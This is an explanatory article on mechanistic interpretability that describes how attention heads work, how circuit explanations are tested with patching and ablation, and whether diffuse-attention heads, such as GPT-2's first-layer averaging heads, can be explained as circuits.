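# Can circuit methods explain attention heads that spread their attention over many positions?

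## What does an attention head compute, and what is a circuit explanation?

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one place in a text to another. Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models, and a large one has thousands of heads. Some heads work much like a lookup: for each word, they pick out one earlier word and copy something about it. Others spread their attention over dozens or thousands of words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, have good accounts of many lookup heads as *circuits*, small sets of identified parts that pass specific information to one another. Researchers disagree about whether the spread-out heads can be described the same way.

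### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model's size. These vectors go through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention block, with several heads running in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

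Each block adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector at a position is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this sum the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, bases its analysis of small transformers on this additive structure. Because the outputs add up, researchers can split the stream into the contributions of single heads and study each head as if it ran alone. The MLPs never mix positions, so an earlier word can influence a later position only through an attention head.

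### What a head calculates

Write $i$ for the *query position*, the position that is gathering information, and $j$ for a *key position*, one it may gather from. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors there, the head calculates

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

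The number $s_{ij}$ is the *attention score* of the pair. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores for one query position into positive weights that sum to 1, and these weights are the *attention pattern*. The output $h_i$ is a weighted sum of transformed vectors, which the head adds to the residual stream at $i$. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that writes from left to right has no access to later tokens. (Working implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which one can fold into the matrices.)

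The four matrices are learned in training and stay the same for every text. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the score, so together they determine where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this pair the *QK circuit*. $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear only in the output. They form the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and how it writes the result. Each pair projects the residual stream into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The *rank* of each combined matrix, meaning the number of independent directions it uses, can't exceed that number of dimensions.

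In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, one can multiply these matrices out into two tables over the vocabulary. One lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the other lists which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. Together, the tables give rules of the form "if *keep* came earlier and the present word is *in*, raise *mind*". A head that raises both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay* must also raise *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind*, because its OV circuit acts only on *keep*, not on the word at the query position. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models' weights, which is decent evidence that the split between where a head attends and what it outputs describes something real about the network.

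In the softmax, raising one key position's score lowers the weight on every other position. But once the weights are computed, each position contributes a separate term to the output.

### One row, worked twice

Take a query position with four keys to choose from, and two possible sets of scores.

| Scores | Exponentials | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1 | 403.4, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 0.98, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007 |
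| 1.2, 1, 1, 1 | 3.3, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 0.29, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 |

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, and the ratio between two weights grows exponentially with the difference. In *sharp attention*, one token gets nearly all the weight. With scores of 6, 1, 1, 1, the first token's weight is about 148 times that of each other token. The output is almost exactly the first token's vector after the OV circuit has transformed it, so "the head looked up the first token" is a good description. In *diffuse attention*, the weight is spread over many tokens. With scores of 1.2, 1, 1, 1, the first token's weight is only about 1.2 times that of each other token. The output is close to a plain average of all four transformed vectors, and the same description would leave out 71% of the weight.

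Attention weights can be slightly misleading because a head's output also depends on the size of the vectors it moves. When a head has no relevant information to move, it often puts its weight on the first token of the text, which is then called an *attention sink*. The attention pattern looks sharp, but the head has very little effect because the vector it moves from that token is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each weight by the size of the vector at its key position before interpreting the attention pattern.

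### The induction head

The best-known sharp head is the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a prompt that says someone loves visiting Aunt Sally and, a sentence later, stops after "Aunt". The model should predict "Sally". In the standard account, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in models with two attention layers, this prediction takes two heads and four steps.

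1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from "Sally" to the word just before it. It adds to the residual stream at "Sally" the information that the preceding word was "Aunt".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "Aunt" from the token standing there.
3. Its QK circuit gives a high score to any key position whose preceding word matches the query. "Sally" now carries that mark, so most of the weight goes to "Sally".
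4. Its OV circuit copies the identity of the attended token to the second "Aunt", which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next word.

If no earlier match exists, the head attends to the first token and adds next to nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account by running the heads on random token sequences repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though grammar and word frequency are no help on such text. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices, which indicate whether a matrix tends to map a token back to itself. If the account is right, both circuits should do this, because the QK circuit has to match like with like and the OV circuit has to copy. The eigenvalues of both were strongly positive for every induction head in the model. This test could have failed, because the heads had been picked out by the strength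 of their link to the previous-token head, not by its sign.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by this behaviour, so the definition applies to models of any size. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (*prefix matching*), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). They also argue that these heads produce most of a model's ability to predict better as a text gets longer. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large ones. Induction heads do occur in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports prefix-matching scores for the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each score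 is the average attention weight a head places on the positions an induction head would attend to. About 3% of the heads score 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reach 0.98, as sharp as the first row of the table above.

The account is so short because the pattern in step 3 has one source ("Sally"), one destination (the second "Aunt") and one thing copied (which word it was). The same four steps hold for other names, and the account gets no longer if five hundred words separate the two occurrences of "Aunt". But it is slightly oversimplified. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in one of their diagrams, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

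### Circuit explanations and how researchers test them

A *circuit explanation* describes a behaviour as named parts of the network passing named information to one another. The four steps above are a circuit explanation, but the three formulas for a head are not, even though they are exact for every head on every text. Elhage and colleagues made a similar distinction for their one-layer models. They said no algorithmic mystery remained, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that an exact decomposition of a model's output cannot test faithfulness, because it is an accounting identity.

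An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the network's intermediate computations as well as its output. Researchers test this with interventions. They change an activation (the numbers that some part of the network produces on a given input) and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

The bluntest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a part's activation. Researchers may set it to zero, replace it with its average over a dataset, or replace it with its value on a random other input. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on that part, but ablation does not reveal which information in the activation mattered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations encode that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement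 concerns a location, and losing any of these could spoil the answer. Finding little or no effect is also weak evidence that a head is unimportant, because some models contain backup heads that become active when the usual head fails. In one case the paper cites, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was.

*Patching* is more selective, because it replaces an activation with its value from another, chosen input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, describes an experiment with three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its activations are saved. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its Eiffel Tower value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation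 was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. If nothing changes, according to the guide, the information was somewhere else.

That last inference does not always hold, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. Patching the head's output from this *clean* prompt into a *corrupted* run on random words has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", even though the head is essential. Patching the head's output from the random words into the clean run breaks the behaviour, which shows that the head matters. They call patching from clean to corrupted *denoising*, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching from corrupted to clean is *noising*, which tests whether an activation is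 necessary to maintain it. If two parts can each produce the behaviour alone, noising either one changes nothing, but denoising finds both.

Either way, patching only traces the difference between the two prompts. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will find the parts that distinguish the two leaders, but miss any parts that establish that the answer should be a country. The results also depend on the measure used. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may move the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

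These tests deal with one part at a time. To test a whole circuit, researchers keep it running and ablate everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $m$ is the measure of the behaviour, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit alone, $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. If the full model reaches a logit difference of 4, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, the score is 0.75. The same paper also runs the reverse test, *completeness*, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

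A score near 1 is weak evidence that a circuit uses the same algorithm as the full model, because the score only compares outputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can compute a very different function from the full model and still happen to agree with it on one sample. Scores can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model, so the activity outside the set must have been working against the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda regard such negative components as an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full behaviour.

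*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test. It swaps activations for those from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter, throughout the network at once. If the network still performs well, the hypothesis passes, although the test cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. Even the four-step account of induction is incomplete by this standard.

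A single test therefore establishes little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, sets a sensible standard with four conditions: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that weren't used to find the circuit.

### Features and attribution graphs

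Heads and neurons are built into the model, but they are often poor units for an explanation, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things and a single head can do unrelated jobs on different texts. One suspected reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Many researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions in activation space that each represent one recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of Michael Jordan.

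Researchers find features by training a second network as a kind of dictionary. A *sparse autoencoder* takes a layer's activations, expresses them as a combination of a few features from a large stock, and rebuilds the activations from that combination. A *transcoder* takes the input of a layer, usually an MLP, and rebuilds the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features. The average number of features active at once, the *L0*, measures how simple the description is. Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained transcoders whose features can write to the outputs of several layers. Their largest for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Its descriptions were sparse, with 235 features active on an average token, but they had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

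An *attribution graph* uses the active features to explain the model's output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Each edge measures how much one node affects another. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph shows two main routes to "basketball". One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through features for naming a sport, and the other runs from "Michael Jordan" through features related to basketball. The full graphs are enormous, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

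The edges are well defined only if effects add up, and the softmax prevents that. The solution, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, is to run the model once, record the attention patterns, and then treat them as constants. With its attention weights fixed, a head only moves vectors between positions in known proportions. If the model's normalisation factors are also fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The graph then shows what moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there.

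Even what the graph does show is a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes a version with transcoders in place of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues checked it by perturbing features and comparing the effects in this version with those in the original model. The effects one layer later agreed reasonably well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

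An attention head that puts a weight of 0.98 on "Sally" adds one strong connection between two positions to a circuit graph. If a head instead spreads its weight evenly over a thousand positions, it adds a thousand weak connections, and pruning may well remove all of them even if each is correct. Because no token stands out, "it looked up that token" doesn't describe what this head does, and a different kind of explanation is needed.

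## When is attention diffuse, and why does it spread?

An induction head on a repeated name and a head that averages a thousand tokens are opposite extremes, and much attention falls between them. Researchers need a measure of spread to place a head in this range. The usual measures are computed from the attention weights for one query position at a time.

### Measuring spread

Two common choices are the *entropy* of the weights and the *effective number of positions*:

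$$H_i = -\sum_{j} A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}, \qquad N_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} A_{ij}^2} .$$

If one key position has all the weight, $H = 0$ and $N = 1$. With equal weight on $m$ positions, $H = \ln m$ and $N = m$. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) treats entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of attended tokens, so $e^{H}$ estimates that number. For the two rows worked out earlier, scores of 6, 1, 1, 1 give $N = 1.04$, and scores of 1.2, 1, 1, 1 give $N = 3.97$. $e^{H}$ and $N$ differ when the weights are unequal, because squaring makes $N$ depend mostly on the largest weights. Engineers who want to speed up a model by skipping tokens often use a third measure, *coverage*, which is the smallest number of key positions that together hold, say, 95% of the weight.

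Attention sinks can make all three misleading. Suppose a head puts half its weight on the first token and spreads the other half evenly over 100 others. The squared weights sum to $0.5^2 + 100 \times 0.005^2 = 0.2525$, so the effective number is about 4, while $e^{H}$ gives 20. If one leaves out the first token and rescales the rest to sum to 1, both give 100, which is a better description because the head attends equally to those 100 tokens.

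Leaving out the sink can also mislead. A head with 99% of its weight on the first token and 1% spread over 100 others gets the same score of 100, even though it reads almost nothing from them. Describing a head's spread therefore requires both the weight on the sink and the effective number of positions among the rest.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports how much attention several models give to the 1,000 most frequent token types. With the attention sink excluded, heads attend to these types slightly more than their share of positions would predict. Including the sink makes heads appear to avoid common words, because these types then receive only 18–42% of the attention despite filling 64–68% of the positions in the test text.

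### What sinks are for and how models build them

Idle heads attend to sinks because their softmax weights still have to sum to 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. In the paper's example, the marker has the smallest value vector (the vector the head would copy from that position) and the apostrophe has the largest.

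*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one kind of averaging head needs a sink. The head must output the average of all earlier tokens when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it put some weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, its OV circuit would have to map those tokens to nearly zero, and the head then couldn't output their average at the trigger. It therefore has to put almost all its weight on the first token until the trigger comes. Attention that uses a ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero) instead of the softmax can do the task without a sink, because its weights don't have to sum to a fixed total. The same softmax head can therefore look sharp at most positions and diffuse at the few that hold a trigger.

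Sinks are "necessary" here only for an artificial task with vanishingly small error. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports suppressing sinks without making language modelling worse. The two results are compatible, since a real model can presumably tolerate a little noise from an idle head or have a different architecture that avoids the problem.

Barbero and colleagues propose that idle heads have a further benefit: they slow the mixing of vectors from different positions, which after many layers can make the vectors too similar to be useful. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the other tokens' representations changed much more if the opening marker had been removed. They also trained small models on equal amounts of text with different context lengths, and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths.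 In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, they classed a head as a strong sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.8. By this measure, 46% of heads were strong sinks in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. This trend is weaker evidence than the experiments, because larger models may simply have more specialised heads that are idle more of the time.

Circuit methods have worked well on sinks themselves. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in a small GPT-2 model to three parts:

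- The first layer's MLP turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with a few huge entries.
- GPT-2 adds a constant vector, the query bias, to every query.
- The key matrix lines up those huge entries with the query bias, so position 1 gets a high score from every query.

In the layers studied, tokens in the second half of a text gave position 1 an average attention weight of 0.563. Replacing its position encoding with that of position 2 cut this to 0.017, while blanking out the first token's own embedding left it at 0.561, so this attention sink depends on the position and not on the word. But many models without a query bias still form strong sinks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no mechanism is universal. In Llama and Qwen models, Sun and colleagues found that one or two early MLPs produce the huge entries in a token's vector. Normalisation then makes that vector nearly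 constant, and heads can use it as a target. Changing the normalisation removed the huge entries but left the sinks.

### Why attention spreads as texts get longer

Even a head that has learned a lookup tends to lose its sharpness in a long enough text. Suppose the scores for a query differ by at most $D$. The top key position gets the most weight it can when all $n-1$ others score exactly $D$ below it, so

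$$A_{\max} \le \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1} .$$

| Key positions $n$ | Largest possible weight, $D = 5$ | Largest possible weight, $D = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% |

If $D$ stays fixed, every weight shrinks towards zero as the number of positions $n$ grows. To keep half the weight on one key, a head needs $D \ge \ln(n-1)$, which rises slowly, from 4.6 for 100 positions to 13.8 for a million.

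Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention in transformers must spread out as the text gets longer. With a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, the attention scores have a limit that does not depend on the length of the text. So for any head that can attend to the whole text, and any small weight, there is some length at which no position gets more than that weight. The proof doesn't establish whether that length is a thousand tokens or longer than any real text.

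That depends on $D$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread between the highest and lowest scores of 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With 4,000 positions, a spread of 5.69 limits the top weight to about 7%. The widest spread they found in Gemma 2B, 14.78, allows more than 99%. So the limit already constrains an average head at ordinary lengths, but not the sharpest ones. (A first-token weight of 0.8 would need a spread of about 9.7 at this length. If the averages reflect the end of the file, the typical Gemma head wasn't forming a strong sink there.)

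A model's weights allow attention scores to differ by much more than they do in practice. Cohen (2026), in *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention*, multiplied the size of the queries by the size of the keys, measured from the keys' average, for every head of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The product was always at least 24. In the worst case, scores can differ by twice this product, and a difference of 48 would keep attention sharp in a text of any practical length. Heads still spread their attention at these lengths because their actual queries and keys don't come near that worst case.

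Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax at test time raised accuracy on the sets of 16,384 only to 14.0%. Sharpening can't help when a wrong item has the highest score, which also happened in larger sets.

A dispersed lookup looks like an average in a plot of the attention weights, but its QK circuit still implements the lookup. The right explanation would describe the lookup and the context length at which it fails. Longer texts can also contain more relevant material. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) tested how many tokens attention has to keep for a model to predict nearly as well as before. For the same predictions, a longer context raised the number of tokens needed but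 lowered their share of the context. Adding background text without changing the relevant material still raised the number in several models, because it pushed relevant tokens down the ranking.

### Four things that look alike

In the simplest kind of diffuse attention, the head gives every key position nearly the same score, so its output is close to the mean of the transformed vectors across the context. *ART* (2026) describes heads like this in shallow layers, where each token attends almost equally to all the tokens before it. (Some other heads weight tokens by distance alone, which is called a positional kernel.) The content of the text has little or no influence on where such a head attends, so an explanation has to focus on what the head writes.

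A head can also spread its weight because it selects a large set of relevant tokens. A head that attended to every digit in a 10,000-token financial report might have an effective number of 300, but its rule, "attend to digits", would be as short as an induction head's. *ProxyAttn* (2025) has some evidence that broad heads are often selective. In a Llama model reading 8,000 tokens, the heads ranked tokens in largely the same order, especially in deeper layers, and differed mainly in how many of the top-ranked tokens they attended to. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* also found much lower loss from keeping the most attended tokens than from keeping random ones, which suggests that broad attention isn't only averaging. But that test covers the whole model, so it can't show that any particular broad head is selective.

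Several sharp behaviours in one head can look diffuse when combined. Sometimes the spread appears only because the plot averages over queries. If a head puts all its weight on one token for each of ten queries, but at a different distance each time, every row has an effective number of 1 and the average of the ten rows has an effective number of 10. Measuring the spread of each row before averaging avoids this. A head can also mix behaviours within a single row. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, excluding sinks, into twelve operations according to the kind of token it landed on. The twelve accounted for 82.7% of the remaining weight, but the median head's largest operation held less than a quarter of that head's remaining weight. This suggests that most heads are mixtures, but it isn't conclusive, because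 a head that averaged the whole context would also attend to every kind of token and give the same result.

Finally, the head may be idle, with most of its weight on a sink and the rest spread thinly over the other positions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that, at the layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off. The sink weight was keeping the head's output small, so it would be a mistake to count it as reading.

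A behaviour can be spread over many heads without any head's attention being diffuse. Ten heads could each attend sharply to one token and together carry a behaviour that none of them shows clearly alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. Measures of attention spread can't detect it because they are calculated for each head separately.

### Why a weight is not an effect

People often read attention weights as a measure of how much each token matters to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a well-known 2019 dispute over this reading. By its account, Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns very different from the learned ones could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing some that received little attention did great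 damage. In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished *plausibility*, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, either of which a pattern can have without the other.

The existence of an alternative pattern doesn't show that the model ignored the original one, but it does show that an explanation shouldn't stop at the pattern. This objection is especially strong for diffuse heads, because the alternatives are guaranteed to exist. If a head works in 128 dimensions, keeping its output fixed puts 128 linear constraints on the attention weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 adds another. With 1,000 key positions, that leaves at least 871 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. A diffuse pattern has plenty of room for such changes, while a very sharp one has almost none, because nearly all its weights are close to zero and can't become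 negative.

How much a position contributes to a head's output depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight, at sinks and elsewhere. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than the 0.09 from a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1. Heads also differ in the size of their total output. *Mosaic* (2026) found heads that needed many tokens to reproduce their output accurately but had much smaller outputs than the dominant heads in the layer. A list of the heads with the broadest attention may therefore include many that have little effect on the model.

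Averaging itself shrinks the output. If the transformed vectors have equal length $\lVert v \rVert$ and point in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of their weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_i \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 \sum_j A_{ij}^2 = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{N_i} ,$$

so a head with an effective number of 100 writes a vector about a tenth as long. Whatever the attended vectors have in common survives at full strength, however many there are. A diffuse head can therefore have a large effect if its tokens share some property, such as being in French, even though no single one of them has much influence.

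### How common broad heads are

Early accounts of attention focused mostly on sharp heads. Kadem and Zheng write that Clark and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT, an early Google language model, is known for heads that link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they refer to. Barbero and colleagues note that the same study also reported heads that did nothing in particular.

Recent measurements show a lot of broad attention, most of it early in the network. *MOIRA* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) measured how much of the context was needed to cover 95% of Llama-3.1-8B's attention weight on 60 long-document requests. The average was 21.6%, or about 2,160 tokens of a 10,000-token text. The figure was 68% for the first layer and only 9% for several others. These figures are rough for individual heads because they were counted in blocks of 64 tokens and averaged over groups of heads that share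 keys, which makes attention look broader. They also include the attention sink, which makes it look narrower. *Tactic* (2025) also found broader attention in earlier layers, so the difference between layers is probably real.

Even when attention is concentrated on a few tokens, the smaller weights can contain patterns. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fill in hidden parts of attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models. The reconstructions failed on the raw weights because a few tokens with very high weights dominated. When they took logarithms of the weights, the network also recovered the major patterns among the smaller weights.

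Sorting heads permanently into sharp and diffuse is also misleading. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found some heads whose entropy stayed very low throughout a text and others whose entropy changed from query to query. In Nguyen and Nguyen's data, the amount of context one group of heads needed varied between steps, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. In two Qwen models, however, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that each head's score for retrieving distant information hardly changed between documents. A head may well perform the same function across documents while the number of tokens that function requires changes with every query.

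## How can a head that averages the whole context be explained?

Explaining a head that averages hundreds of tokens requires knowing how much weight it gives to tokens at each distance and what each kind of token adds to the average. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out both for six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The paper developed from two LessWrong posts, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* and *Positional kernels of attention heads*.

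### Separating position from content

GPT-2 uses additive position embeddings. Before the first layer, it adds to each token's embedding a vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. The vector at position $j$ is therefore $e_{t_j} + p_j$, where $t_j$ is the token there. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, and writing $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the attention score has four terms:

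$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{e_{t_i}^{\top} M\, p_j + p_i^{\top} M\, p_j}_{a_{ij}} \; + \; \underbrace{e_{t_i}^{\top} M\, e_{t_j} + p_i^{\top} M\, e_{t_j}}_{c_i(t_j)} .$$

For a given query, the first two terms depend only on where the key is, and the last two only on which token it holds. The softmax exponentiates this sum, which turns it into a product:

$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{a_{ik}}}, \qquad f_i(t) = e^{c_i(t)}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_{ij}\, f_i(t_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \kappa_{ik}\, f_i(t_k)} .$$

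Gibson calls $\kappa$ the *positional kernel*, the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. The content factor $f$ raises or lowers each weight. If two positions have equal kernel weight, but $f$ is 3 for the first position's token and 1 for the second's, the first position gets three times as much attention.

The split is approximate because GPT-2 rescales each vector before attention by an amount that depends on the token and its position together. The approximation works because token embeddings are almost at right angles to position embeddings, and the length of the position embeddings changes slowly through the text. On random web texts, Gibson found that the approximate pattern typically put about 5% of the attention weight on different positions than the true pattern did.

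The kernels of the first layer's twelve heads have three shapes.

| Kernel | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Local, mostly the last 5 tokens | 3, 4, 7 | Join word fragments and familiar phrases |
| Slowly decaying, over about 50 tokens | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Average the recent context, except head 1, which finds nearby copies of the current token |
| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | Head 5 finds copies of the current token at any distance; the role of head 11 is unclear |

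A kernel's shape changes little with the current token, and the kernel tends to move with the query position, so one plot describes a head fairly well. But a broad kernel doesn't imply diffuse attention. Head 5 has a nearly uniform kernel but puts almost all its weight on copies of the current token, because the content factor for a match is so large. The induction heads in GPT-2's later layers also have nearly uniform kernels, which makes sense because they have to find a match at any distance. Identifying an averaging head therefore requires both the kernel and the content factor.

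### Why the denominator can be frozen

*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* uses the term *contextual heads* for attention heads with a broad kernel and a content factor that varies little between tokens. Even these heads are hard to explain token by token, because changing one token changes the softmax denominator, and with it the weight on every other token.

The obstacle turns out to be small, because the denominator is itself an average. Call it $Z_i$. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, its variance would be roughly

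$$\operatorname{Var}(Z_i) \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) \sum_j \kappa_{ij}^2 ,$$

which is the variance of the content factor divided by the kernel's effective number of positions. Suppose the content factor has a standard deviation of 40% of its mean. A kernel whose weight falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens has an effective number of about 100, so the denominator would vary by only 4%. For a local head with an effective number of 5, it would vary by 18%.

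Words in real text aren't independent, so this calculation can only suggest where to look. Gibson therefore measured the denominators at the middle of the context window in 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the query token. Each head's denominators clustered around a central value, some much more tightly than others. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most, because they weight very common words such as "of" and "and" differently from other words, and texts differ in how many of these common words they contain. Program code gave unusual denominators for heads 6 and 8, as did the Bible, whose verse breaks add many newline characters.

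A head's denominator is therefore fairly stable within one text, but it depends on the kind of text and can't be determined from the model's weights alone. *Positional kernels of attention heads* runs the model once on a single *calibration text* with an average density of common words, and uses the denominator each head has there for every other text. On ordinary prose, the estimated error from fixing the denominators this way is at most 25% for heads 6 and 8 and considerably smaller for the others.

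Unlike an attribution graph, which freezes the whole attention pattern, this leaves a formula that still predicts how much attention each token gets.

### Six heads as one circuit

With a frozen denominator $\bar Z_h$ for each head $h$, each token's contribution no longer depends on the other tokens. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have such similar kernels that Gibson replaced them all with one median kernel and added the heads together. (It is tempting to infer that heads with very different kernels can't share a behaviour, but a component can act across heads with different ranges.) The combined output is roughly

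$$o_i \approx \sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij}\, g(t_j), \qquad g(t) = \sum_{h} \frac{f_h(t)}{\bar Z_h}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, e_t .$$

Here $g(t)$ is one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. The six heads together compute a running average of these vectors, weighted towards recent tokens. This average is close to a *bag of words*, an old representation in text classification that records which words occur and ignores their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce nearly the same output. If the approximation holds, the topic, language or style of a text can affect this output only through the tokens it contains.

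The first layer's MLP takes the result as input. Multiplying $g(t)$ by a neuron's input weights gives one number for each token, which measures how strongly that token promotes or inhibits the neuron's firing. A neuron's response to context then fits in a list of about 50,000 numbers, compared with the 2.5 billion entries in a full table of token pairs. Most of this reduction comes from fixing the query token as "the", since every other query token would strictly need its own list.

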